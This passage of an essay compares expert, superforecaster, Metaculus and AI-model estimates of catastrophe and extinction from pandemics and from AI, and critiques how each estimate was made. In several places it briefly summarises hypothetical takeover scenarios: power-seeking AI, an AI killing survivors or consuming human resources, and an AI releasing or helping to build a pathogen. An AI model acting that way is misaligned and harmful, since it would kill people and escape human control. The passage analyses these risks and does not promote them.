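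The survey's 2% for engineered pandemics is therefore about 140 times the highest estimate from the power law and 250 to 12,500 times the estimates from laboratory accidents. The calculations are easier to check than the survey, but each ends with a guess that largely determines the result. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If the right number were 1 in 100, the highest laboratory estimate would be 0.8%, close to the survey's.

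The terrorism estimate is also biased upward. The formula describes attacks that kill at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 in the records the authors use killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would make the estimate at least 20 times smaller. However, both calculations rely on past data, and the authors expect most of the future risk to come from technology that makes advanced weapons cheaper and easier to build. They therefore consider both results conservative, but think even these could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

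### Ord's estimates and the forecasting crowd

The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He put the total risk from all sources at 1 in 6.

Ord acknowledged that these estimates are his own judgments. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers should "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". If each figure could be three times too high or too low, AI could be anywhere from a third as dangerous as pandemics to 27 times as dangerous.

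Other estimates of the AI risk were even further apart. Hadshar lists two of them next to Ord's. Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the question into steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
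- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems seek power and do more than about a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14% by 2070. Further steps, from serious damage to the permanent loss of human control, lowered Carlsmith's estimate to 5%. Fodor put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0005% by 2120, one twenty-thousandth of Ord's figure for a somewhat broader outcome. Breaking the question into steps lets critics identify which one seems wrong, but the probability given to each step is still a judgment.

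Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines into a community forecast. According to Williams, its users in 2021 gave a 0.17% chance that a biological catastrophe would reduce the world's population by more than 95% by 2100. They were much less worried about disease than Ord or the 2008 respondents were. For AI, Hadshar cites 3.99% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and lists 1.9% under extinction. Metaculus users practice on questions that resolve within months or years, but no one could score their extinction forecasts if extinction happened.

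### What the ratios compare

The table adds natural and engineered pandemics together where a source gives both. The last column divides the AI figure by the pandemic figure.

| Source | Outcome | Horizon | Pandemics | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | At least 1 billion deaths | 2100 | 15% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 2100 | 2.05% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Infinite threshold | 2115 | 6% | 0–10% | 0 to 1.7 |
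| Pamlin and Armstrong | Infinite impact | 2115 | 0.01% | 0–10% | 0 to about 1,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction | One century | 0.00016% to 2% | No estimate | None |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3.3% | 10% | 3 |
| Metaculus | Population falls by over 95% (pandemics); extinction (AI) | 2100 | 0.17% | 1.9% | 11 |

The figures in a column don't all refer to the same event. Some of Ord's existential catastrophes leave billions of people alive, so they wouldn't count as extinction in the 2008 survey. Ord expected most of the risk from natural pandemics to come from a permanent collapse of civilization rather than from extinction. A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, so it should be more likely than extinction. The Metaculus users nevertheless gave it a lower probability than the 2008 respondents gave extinction from disease, so the difference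 in definitions can't explain that gap.

The 2008 survey's questions about pandemics and AI differ slightly. Participants estimated deaths from the single largest pandemic of each kind, but total deaths from AI over the whole period. This difference could raise the AI figures for the lower death tolls, but it hardly matters for extinction, which can happen only once.

Comparing estimates across a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because the same people answered about both risks and mostly used the same definition. The clearest example is the 2008 survey, whose respondents rated pandemics three times as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI more than twice as likely as pandemics to kill everyone.

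### Thorstad's criticism of the biological figures

The philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues in *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord's estimates for disease have very little support. Thorstad accepts most of the facts in Ord's chapter on pandemics but denies that they justify the estimates.

Ord's main evidence that natural pandemics pose little risk is that civilization recovered from the Black Death and other great plagues, and that the fossil record points to a low rate of natural extinction. Like Manheim, Ord then argues that the risk may have changed since, so this evidence no longer proves that it is tiny. Thorstad replies that this doesn't justify choosing 1 in 10,000, because probabilities can be far smaller than that. He doubts anyone believes that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe.

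His objections to the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics go through Ord's evidence piece by piece:

- **Laboratory escapes.** Ord lists accidents at secure laboratories and concludes that even the strictest safety level is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 influenza. Thorstad answers that such a pandemic wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. The largest death toll in Gryphon Scientific's study was 80 million.
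- **State weapons programs.** Ord describes a Soviet program that employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that, in 20 years, it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that a state might build a pathogen that threatens everyone as a deterrent, but Thorstad points out that nuclear weapons already deter enemies and are easier to aim.
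- **Small groups.** Ord warns that cheaper biotechnology will put dangerous methods within reach of people like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas and failed to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad replies that a wish to kill doesn't show an ability to end humanity. He also disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity at all, a claim that Millett and Snyder-Beattie make too.

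Thorstad also criticizes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations, which he says have little credible support even though most of them are far below Ord's estimate. *Critical review of The Precipice* raises a similar concern about Ord's book and adds that exaggerated estimates could discredit people who warn about real dangers. Ord also cautions against this.

One of the readers who commented on Thorstad's post objected to the COVID-19 comparison because the disease killed well under 5% of the people it infected. The reader thought a better test was to imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier, and ask how many would kill more than half of those infected. The same reader pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, so the failures of Soviet scientists in the 1980s are weak evidence of what a weapons program could do in 2085, and nobody can have direct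 evidence about that yet.

Another commenter thought past data could still help. Researchers could check whether laboratory accidents became more common as DNA sequencing became cheaper, then project the trend forward, allowing for future improvements in vaccines and protective equipment. The commenter nevertheless found Ord's figure ad hoc.

Thorstad's claim that most experts are skeptical of such high estimates also drew criticism. One reader traced it to two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. In 2022, the year before Thorstad's post, the XPT's biorisk experts gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens. That is closer to Ord's 3.3% than to a negligible risk, but only seven of them answered.

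Thorstad is right that Ord's evidence doesn't single out 1 in 30, since it would fit 1 in 300 about as well. The point about future technology is a good reason not to infer from past failures that the risk is negligible, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. The same complaint applies at least as strongly to Ord's AI figure, because AI had no laboratory accidents or weapons programs to argue about. Anyone who divided the pandemic figure by ten but left the AI figure alone would conclude that AI is 30 times as dangerous as pandemics, only because they had examined the pandemic figure more closely. Thorstad doesn't do this, since he also criticizes Carlsmith's report on AI in the same series.

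### How earlier figures reappear in later ones

The 2008 survey's 2% for engineered pandemics and Ord's 3.3% roughly agree, but they are not entirely separate findings, because the people behind them knew one another's work well. Pamlin and Armstrong's report lists Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Armstrong and Snyder-Beattie as staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Every source in the table except Metaculus has at least one of these five as an author.

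Some of the numbers are also copied directly from other sources. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates comes from the 2008 survey, so counting both counts the same answers twice. Pamlin and Armstrong's AI range also draws on that survey. At least three of the extinction risk assessments in these sources therefore draw on the same 2008 respondents.

It is harder to tell how much a published number influences later forecasters who don't cite it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that readers could anchor on Ord's figures, starting from his numbers and adjusting too little. By 2021, Metaculus users could look up both Ord's book and the 2008 survey before making a forecast. Their much lower figure for disease suggests that they didn't simply copy either one. This makes Metaculus the most independent source in the table, though its users may still have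 started from the same arguments.

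## The 2022 tournament that asked about both risks

The organizers of the XPT gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts shared definitions, which most earlier estimates lacked. The superforecasters rated AI and pathogens almost equally likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but rated AI about 32 times as likely to cause extinction. The domain experts rated AI about three times as likely as pathogens to cause each outcome. These ratios should be interpreted cautiously because participants debated AI for months, while the organizers kept catastrophe and extinction from disease out of the debate.

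### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock had found little to build on beyond Ord's estimates, a quick survey at a conference and some policy reports. People used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction, so the team spent about six months writing its own definitions.

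Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT's organizers therefore rewarded good explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

The tournament's public call for experts, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 to people who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally", and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Concern about human extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the selected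 experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields. They compared their reasoning and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
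4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Every participant had to answer the main questions about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Each team also wrote a shared document with the best case for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower ones, and the points its members couldn't settle.

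#### Paying for accuracy and persuasion

For the short-run questions, the organizers set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. To encourage persuasion, they also paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were. Karger and his co-authors had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved quickly. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another earned money for being close to the truth,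 and a third earned money for being close to the superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

Hadshar counts the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivized, but the incentive was indirect because rewards depended on participants' predictions about other people. The published medians are mostly of participants' own beliefs, which were not rewarded. These medians may still be better than a conference survey's, but mainly because participants spent months on the questions.

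#### Few changes of mind

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Forecasts moved most clearly on extinction from AI, where the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger gives this convergence little weight because the news may also have influenced participants, and the usual test of statistical significance assumes that their forecasts are independent.

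Participants gave practical reasons why persuasion was difficult. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled spending 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. By the end, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out.

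### The disease questions that nobody debated

The tournament's funders worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. People arguing about whether a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might work out and write down how to make one. The organizers therefore asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, and didn't ask for explanations.

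| | AI | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| When participants answered | During the four stages | In surveys before and after |
| Written explanations | Yes | No |
| Team debate | Yes | No |
| Superforecasters behind the final medians | 88 | 73 |
| Domain experts behind the final medians | 30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction | 7 |

All 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but the second had only seven answers. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so it could change a lot if one or two people changed their minds.

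The answers about extinction changed considerably between the two surveys, even though nobody had debated the question. Williams reports that the superforecasters' medians fell by an order of magnitude for both natural and engineered pathogens. The experts' median fell by the same factor for natural pathogens but rose slightly for engineered ones. Dropouts don't explain these changes, because they also appear among people who completed both surveys. Months of practice with small probabilities may have contributed, as may the debate about a less severe outcome, pathogens that kill 1% of humanity, but it is hard to tell without written explanations.

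The superforecasters' final estimate for extinction from AI was 32 times their estimate for extinction from pathogens. Most of that gap seems to come from their lowering the pathogen estimates, for reasons they never had to give. If those medians fell exactly tenfold, their initial values added up to about 0.12%. The initial median for AI was 0.5%, only about four times as high. "An order of magnitude" is imprecise, but a drop of anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold would still put the starting ratio at only about 2 to 8.

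### The medians to 2100

The table gives the final medians from the XPT. The experts for each row are specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
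| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Adding the natural and engineered figures gives a total for disease that can be compared with AI.

| Group | Outcome | Pathogens | AI | Ratio of AI to pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 1.8% | 2.13% | 1.2 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.012% | 0.38% | 32 |
| Domain experts | Catastrophe | 3.85% | 12% | 3.1 |
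| Domain experts | Extinction | 1.01% | 3% | 3.0 |

The totals for disease are approximate, since the sum of two medians isn't generally the median of people's sums. Leaving out natural pathogens raises the superforecasters' ratios to 2.7 for catastrophe and 38 for extinction. With natural pathogens included, the catastrophe ratio of 1.2 is too close to 1 to show that the superforecasters considered AI the greater danger, but the extinction ratio of 32 is too large for any plausible rounding error to explain.

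The superforecasters and experts came closest to agreeing about natural pathogens. Astral Codex Ten argues that the groups agreed where there is clear historical data and disagreed about things that have never happened. Karger noticed a similar pattern for natural causes of extinction such as asteroids, where both groups' medians were about 0.004%. This explanation only partly fits natural pathogens. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of catastrophe, but the experts' estimate for extinction was more than five times the superforecasters'.

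The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 4%, ahead of both AI and disease, but only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters' choice therefore matched their ranking for extinction more closely than their ranking for catastrophe. They may also have thought that AI safety was short of money.

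The AI forecasts also predate much of what people now know about AI. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their answers. On Metaculus, by contrast, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten.

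### Why the superforecasters' ratio jumps

The ratio rises sharply because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to kill everyone than a pandemic catastrophe was. The table separates the two kinds of pathogen and adds the experts. It again divides each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen | 1 in 560 | 1 in 85 |
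| Engineered pathogen | 1 in 80 | 1 in 3 |
| AI | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |

The two groups differ most on engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts' medians imply that a third of catastrophes from engineered pathogens would end in extinction. The AI experts' view of AI is similar, so the experts' ratio stays near three. The superforecasters apparently expected most people to survive even an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity.

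They didn't have to explain these answers, but Astral Codex Ten suggests a likely reason. Even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands or isolated Amazon tribes, but an AI system with a reason to kill everyone could hunt down the survivors.

In their written arguments about AI, which Hadshar summarizes, some participants pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others described ways it could kill people without having to find them, such as using up resources that humans need or cooling the planet for its own purposes.

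An AI catastrophe could stop short of extinction in several ways. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people might win a war against the AI, that a victorious AI might let the survivors live, or that the AI might only help terrorists build a biological weapon. The last would also be a disaster caused by an engineered pathogen.

The exact ratio of 32 is less reliable than its direction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen is only 1 in 10,000, and their past accuracy is weak evidence that they can estimate such small probabilities well. Individual answers to the XPT's extinction questions also varied widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that, for four categories of extinction risk, the 95th percentile answer was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th percentile answer, even after excluding everyone who answered zero.

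### Comparing one group of experts with another

The experts' ratios could partly reflect differences between AI specialists and biorisk specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. When one person estimates both risks, that belief shifts both estimates in the same direction and largely cancels out of the ratio, but this doesn't happen when one group judges AI and another judges disease. If the AI specialists were more pessimistic in general, the comparison would overstate AI's relative danger.

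A better comparison would use all the experts' answers about both risks. Williams reports that the experts as a single group considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction. So did the generalists in existential risk, and specialists judging risks outside their own fields. This ranking excludes natural pathogens because it covers only risks that people create. It still suggests that AI's higher position doesn't depend on AI specialists judging their own field, though it doesn't establish whether a ratio of three is about right.

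Williams also says that domain experts judging their own fields ranked biological risk lowest. That is hard to reconcile with the published extinction figures, in which biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens 1% and nuclear experts gave nuclear war about 0.5%. Both Williams's ranking and the published figures put AI above disease.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their track records therefore don't settle which ratio to prefer.

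### Pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity

Participants did debate one question about large-scale death from disease. They estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people at the 2022 population) within a five-year period before 2100.

| Pathogen | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered | 4% | 10.25% |

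For natural pathogens, the teams started from historical base rates, which they put at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. The most common choice, 0.3% to 0.35%, gives about a 21% to 24% chance of at least one such epidemic over the 78 years to 2100, and several teams calculated similar figures.

Both groups' final forecasts were far below the usual base rate. The superforecasters' median of 3.63% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, a sixth of that rate, and the experts' 8.14% is equivalent to about a third of it. Even the lowest base rate the teams considered, 0.1% a year, would give 7.5% by 2100, twice the superforecasters' median.

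The most common reason for lower estimates was progress in medicine. Antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance can all limit an epidemic, and people are healthier than they were in earlier centuries. Most participants expected the tools for fighting disease to keep improving. One team added that many of the worst past epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as when Europeans brought smallpox to the Americas. Because the world is now so connected, few such populations are left, and a comparable disaster would probably need a new human pathogen.

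Participants also gave reasons to expect more risk than in the past, including faster travel, aging populations, and changes in climate, farming and settlement that may bring more pathogens into contact with people. Williams notes that the teams often listed such considerations without weighing them against one another. Their written arguments therefore explain why the medians are below the base rate, but not why the superforecasters' median is one-sixth of it.

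Astral Codex Ten finds both groups' answers reasonable, given how much medicine has improved. The simulations by Madhav and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they already include modern medicine and public health measures yet imply a 36% chance by 2100 of a pandemic that kills at least 100 million people. The superforecasters' estimate for a slightly smaller death toll was about a tenth of that. One of these estimates must be badly wrong, and the superforecasters published no calculation to check.

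For a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' estimate is instead the higher one, at 1%, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% from extending the simulations. The superforecasters' two medians imply that more than a quarter of natural pandemics that kill 1% of humanity would go on to kill 10%, while the biorisk experts' medians imply about a tenth. Both shares fall within the range of the power laws fitted to past epidemics, so the superforecasters' unusual answer is probably their estimate for the smaller pandemic, which is also the one they debated.

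### Arguments about engineered pathogens

For engineered pathogens, participants first had to decide what counted as a precedent. Some wanted to count only confirmed attacks that killed enough people to meet the question's threshold. Others wanted to add failed or suspected attacks, or cases in which someone would have used a biological weapon if they could have obtained one. They disagreed in the same way about laboratory escapes and near misses. Most chose the strict count, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons.

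The main exception was state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. Most forecasters counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China during the Second World War. Some also counted colonists' use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples, or the siege of Caffa in 1346. According to one account, the attackers at Caffa introduced the plague to Europe, which would make the Black Death partly a result of biological warfare. Williams cites several sources that consider this unlikely.

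The arguments for a high estimate were mostly about technology. Most teams expected pathogens to become easier to make or modify, so that more people would be able to create a dangerous one. Several forecasters also thought that creating such a pathogen would be easier than defending against it. Participants disagreed about how hard it would be to make a suitable virus and about whether anyone who had made one would succeed in using it.

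The skeptics mainly argued that biological weapons are of little use. They said that an attacker can't control whom a contagious disease infects, that the weapons are difficult and expensive to develop, and that there is no clear historical example of an effective one. One forecaster wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive for a state", given that guns, poisons and nuclear weapons are easier to aim.

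Other participants replied that some people might want a weapon because it kills indiscriminately. A country without nuclear weapons could use it as a deterrent, and a group that wanted to kill everyone wouldn't care about aiming. Technology might also remove some of the drawbacks, since an attacker might immunize its own population first or design a pathogen that affects only people with certain genes.

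The skeptics' argument is stronger for planned attacks by governments than for accidents or attacks by groups that want to end humanity, where incentives are least useful for predicting what will happen. An engineered pathogen can escape from a laboratory without anyone having a strategic reason to release it.

### The experts' missing attacks

The organizers also asked about specific ways a biological disaster could start. Participants estimated the expected number of events by 2050, so an answer of 0.5 could mean a 50% chance of one event or a 25% chance of two.

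| Event by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape that kills at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Attack by a non-state group that kills at least 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Attack by a state that kills at least 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attack by a non-state group that kills at least 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attack by a state that kills at least 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |

These answers are higher than the historical rate for smaller attacks. No non-state group is suspected of having killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, yet the experts expected two such attacks in 28 years. They also expected an expert panel to conclude that 10.5 countries had biological weapons programs by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 7. Both groups thought Russia and North Korea were the most likely to have one.

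The experts' answers for large attacks are much harder to reconcile with their overall estimates. They gave an engineered pathogen a 10.25% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance of killing more than 10%. But their medians for attacks that kill even 100,000 people were zero, so at least half of those who answered expected none. They also did not expect more laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did.

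The superforecasters' estimates are more consistent with each other than the experts' are. Under the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, attacks 100 times as deadly should be a tenth as common. The superforecasters expected two attacks with at least 1,000 deaths and about 0.19 with at least 100,000, which is almost exactly a tenth. The experts expected 3.4 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, so the same rule would give 0.34 with at least 100,000.

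Williams offers two explanations. The first is that one or both groups estimated the overall risk without tying it to particular ways a disaster could happen. If so, the experts' 3% may reflect a general sense of danger that would shrink if they had to specify its source. The second is that the experts were thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, a group or an organization, so an AI system acting alone might not count.

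There are also more mundane explanations. The questions about attacks stopped at 2050, while the overall estimates ran to 2100, so experts who expected most of the danger after 2050 could give both answers without contradicting themselves. An accident with an engineered strain could cause a catastrophe without any attack. The question about large attacks asked for a number of events, so people who believed there was a small chance of one may have written zero when they should have written 0.05. Most of the biological questions were optional, so the experts who answered them weren't necessarily the seven whose forecasts produced the 3%.

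The later dates and the rounding could explain much of the mismatch even if the experts judged the risk correctly. They don't explain why the experts considered extinction from an engineered pathogen 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the experts were thinking of pathogens released by AI systems, some of the risk they assigned to disease is also AI risk, so the ratio of three compares overlapping categories.

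## Panels and surveys on AI catastrophe in 2025 and 2026

The XPT's figures for AI are now four years old. In mid-2026 a much larger panel of AI experts gave a median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 10% for a catastrophe from any cause. Four AI models that answered similar questions in September had medians of 12.3% and 19%. The two sets of estimates differ mostly on AI. Subtracting the AI median from the total leaves roughly 5% to 7% in both for all other causes, including pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who work at AI companies give far higher estimates, usually for a worse outcome.

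### LEAP's ninth survey

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of LEAP from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from any source and the probability that AI would directly cause one. The questions used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for conditional forecasts. In its "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is little more than a capable assistant to human workers. In its "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe. The first row comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

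| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without any assumption about AI progress, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. AI accounts for about half of each estimate.

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold. This matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach 800 million deaths. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

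The 5% in the first row should be an average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Those weights are hard to recover from LEAP because panelists were asked to predict a collective judgment, not simply to give their own probability for each scenario. After readers found an error involving these figures, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

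The institute also divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Calculating this ratio for each person is better than dividing one median by another, because each ratio then reflects a view that somebody holds. Experts who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a low share thought other dangers were substantial on their own.

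The institute's summary of the wave gives these catastrophe medians only for experts. It does give superforecasters' medians for "major harm" from AI, which can mean as few as 50 deaths. Superforecasters put the chance of such harm by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Their higher estimate is a little surprising, because superforecasters in the XPT were far less worried about AI than the AI experts were. They may well still think that AI disasters seldom become catastrophes, but we can't infer from a forecast about 50 deaths whether the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% has gone up or down.

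### A different panel, not a change of mind

The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5%. The two groups are mostly different kinds of people, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. The XPT's 30 AI experts had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk, while LEAP's panel is more than ten times as large and includes economists and policy specialists.

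A change in a panel's membership can by itself move the median a long way. If 30 people all say 12% and 40 newcomers who all say 3% join them, the median drops from 12% to 3% even though nobody changed their estimate.

The timing of the forecasts further weakens the case that worry has fallen. For 2030, the XPT's AI experts gave 0.35%, almost the same as LEAP's 0.3%. But the XPT's forecast covered a little over eight years and LEAP's about four and a half, so LEAP's medians imply a yearly risk before 2030 that is about 50% higher. LEAP's forecasts are clearly lower only for 2050 (2%, against the XPT's 5%) and 2100 (5%, against 12%).

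Researchers have to ask the same people twice to measure whether they have changed their minds, and LEAP's organizers have begun to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how they returned for the first time to a question from the panel's first wave in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the catastrophe questions would measure changes of opinion better than any comparison with the XPT.

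### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four highest-scoring models on an index that combines many capability tests, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute repeats the exercise every week and publishes the median of the four answers.

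The forecasts in the table are from September 10, 2026.

| Period | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

For 2050, the models' median estimate for AI is 6%, three times the LEAP experts' median. Individual models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four estimates is the average of the middle two, the three models other than Opus 5 must all have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was closer to the human experts than to the other models.

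The panel is small, with only four models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. They were probably trained on much the same text, so three similar answers from them are weaker evidence than three from people who had worked separately. The models can also look up the XPT, Ord's book and LEAP during their research. Their accuracy on short-run questions is now close to that of superforecasters, but this may not carry over to a forecast for 2100.

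Timing could also explain some of the gap with LEAP. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, to September 8. That was three months after the LEAP survey closed and two days before the models answered. Human experts surveyed that week might have given higher estimates too.

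The models forecast a higher risk when they assume faster AI progress. The institute asked each model to predict the best score on the capability index six months ahead, then to assume a score at the 75th percentile of its prediction. This raised the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP found a much larger effect, but from a much stronger assumption, that AI would reach human-level ability at nearly everything by 2030.

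AIRO also tracks biological risk, but on a different scale from its catastrophe forecasts. The models estimate the cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, excluding natural pandemics, and illness or economic damage can count in place of deaths. At one level of the scale, 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage are equivalent. These forecasts therefore can't be used with the 12.3% for AI to calculate a ratio of biological to AI risk.

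### What is left for pandemics

Neither LEAP's nor AIRO's catastrophe forecasts separate out pandemics. The nearest substitute is the total risk minus the AI risk. The table adds the XPT superforecasters for comparison, and all figures cover the period to 2100.

| Source | Any cause | AI | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 9.05% | 2.13% | 6.9% |
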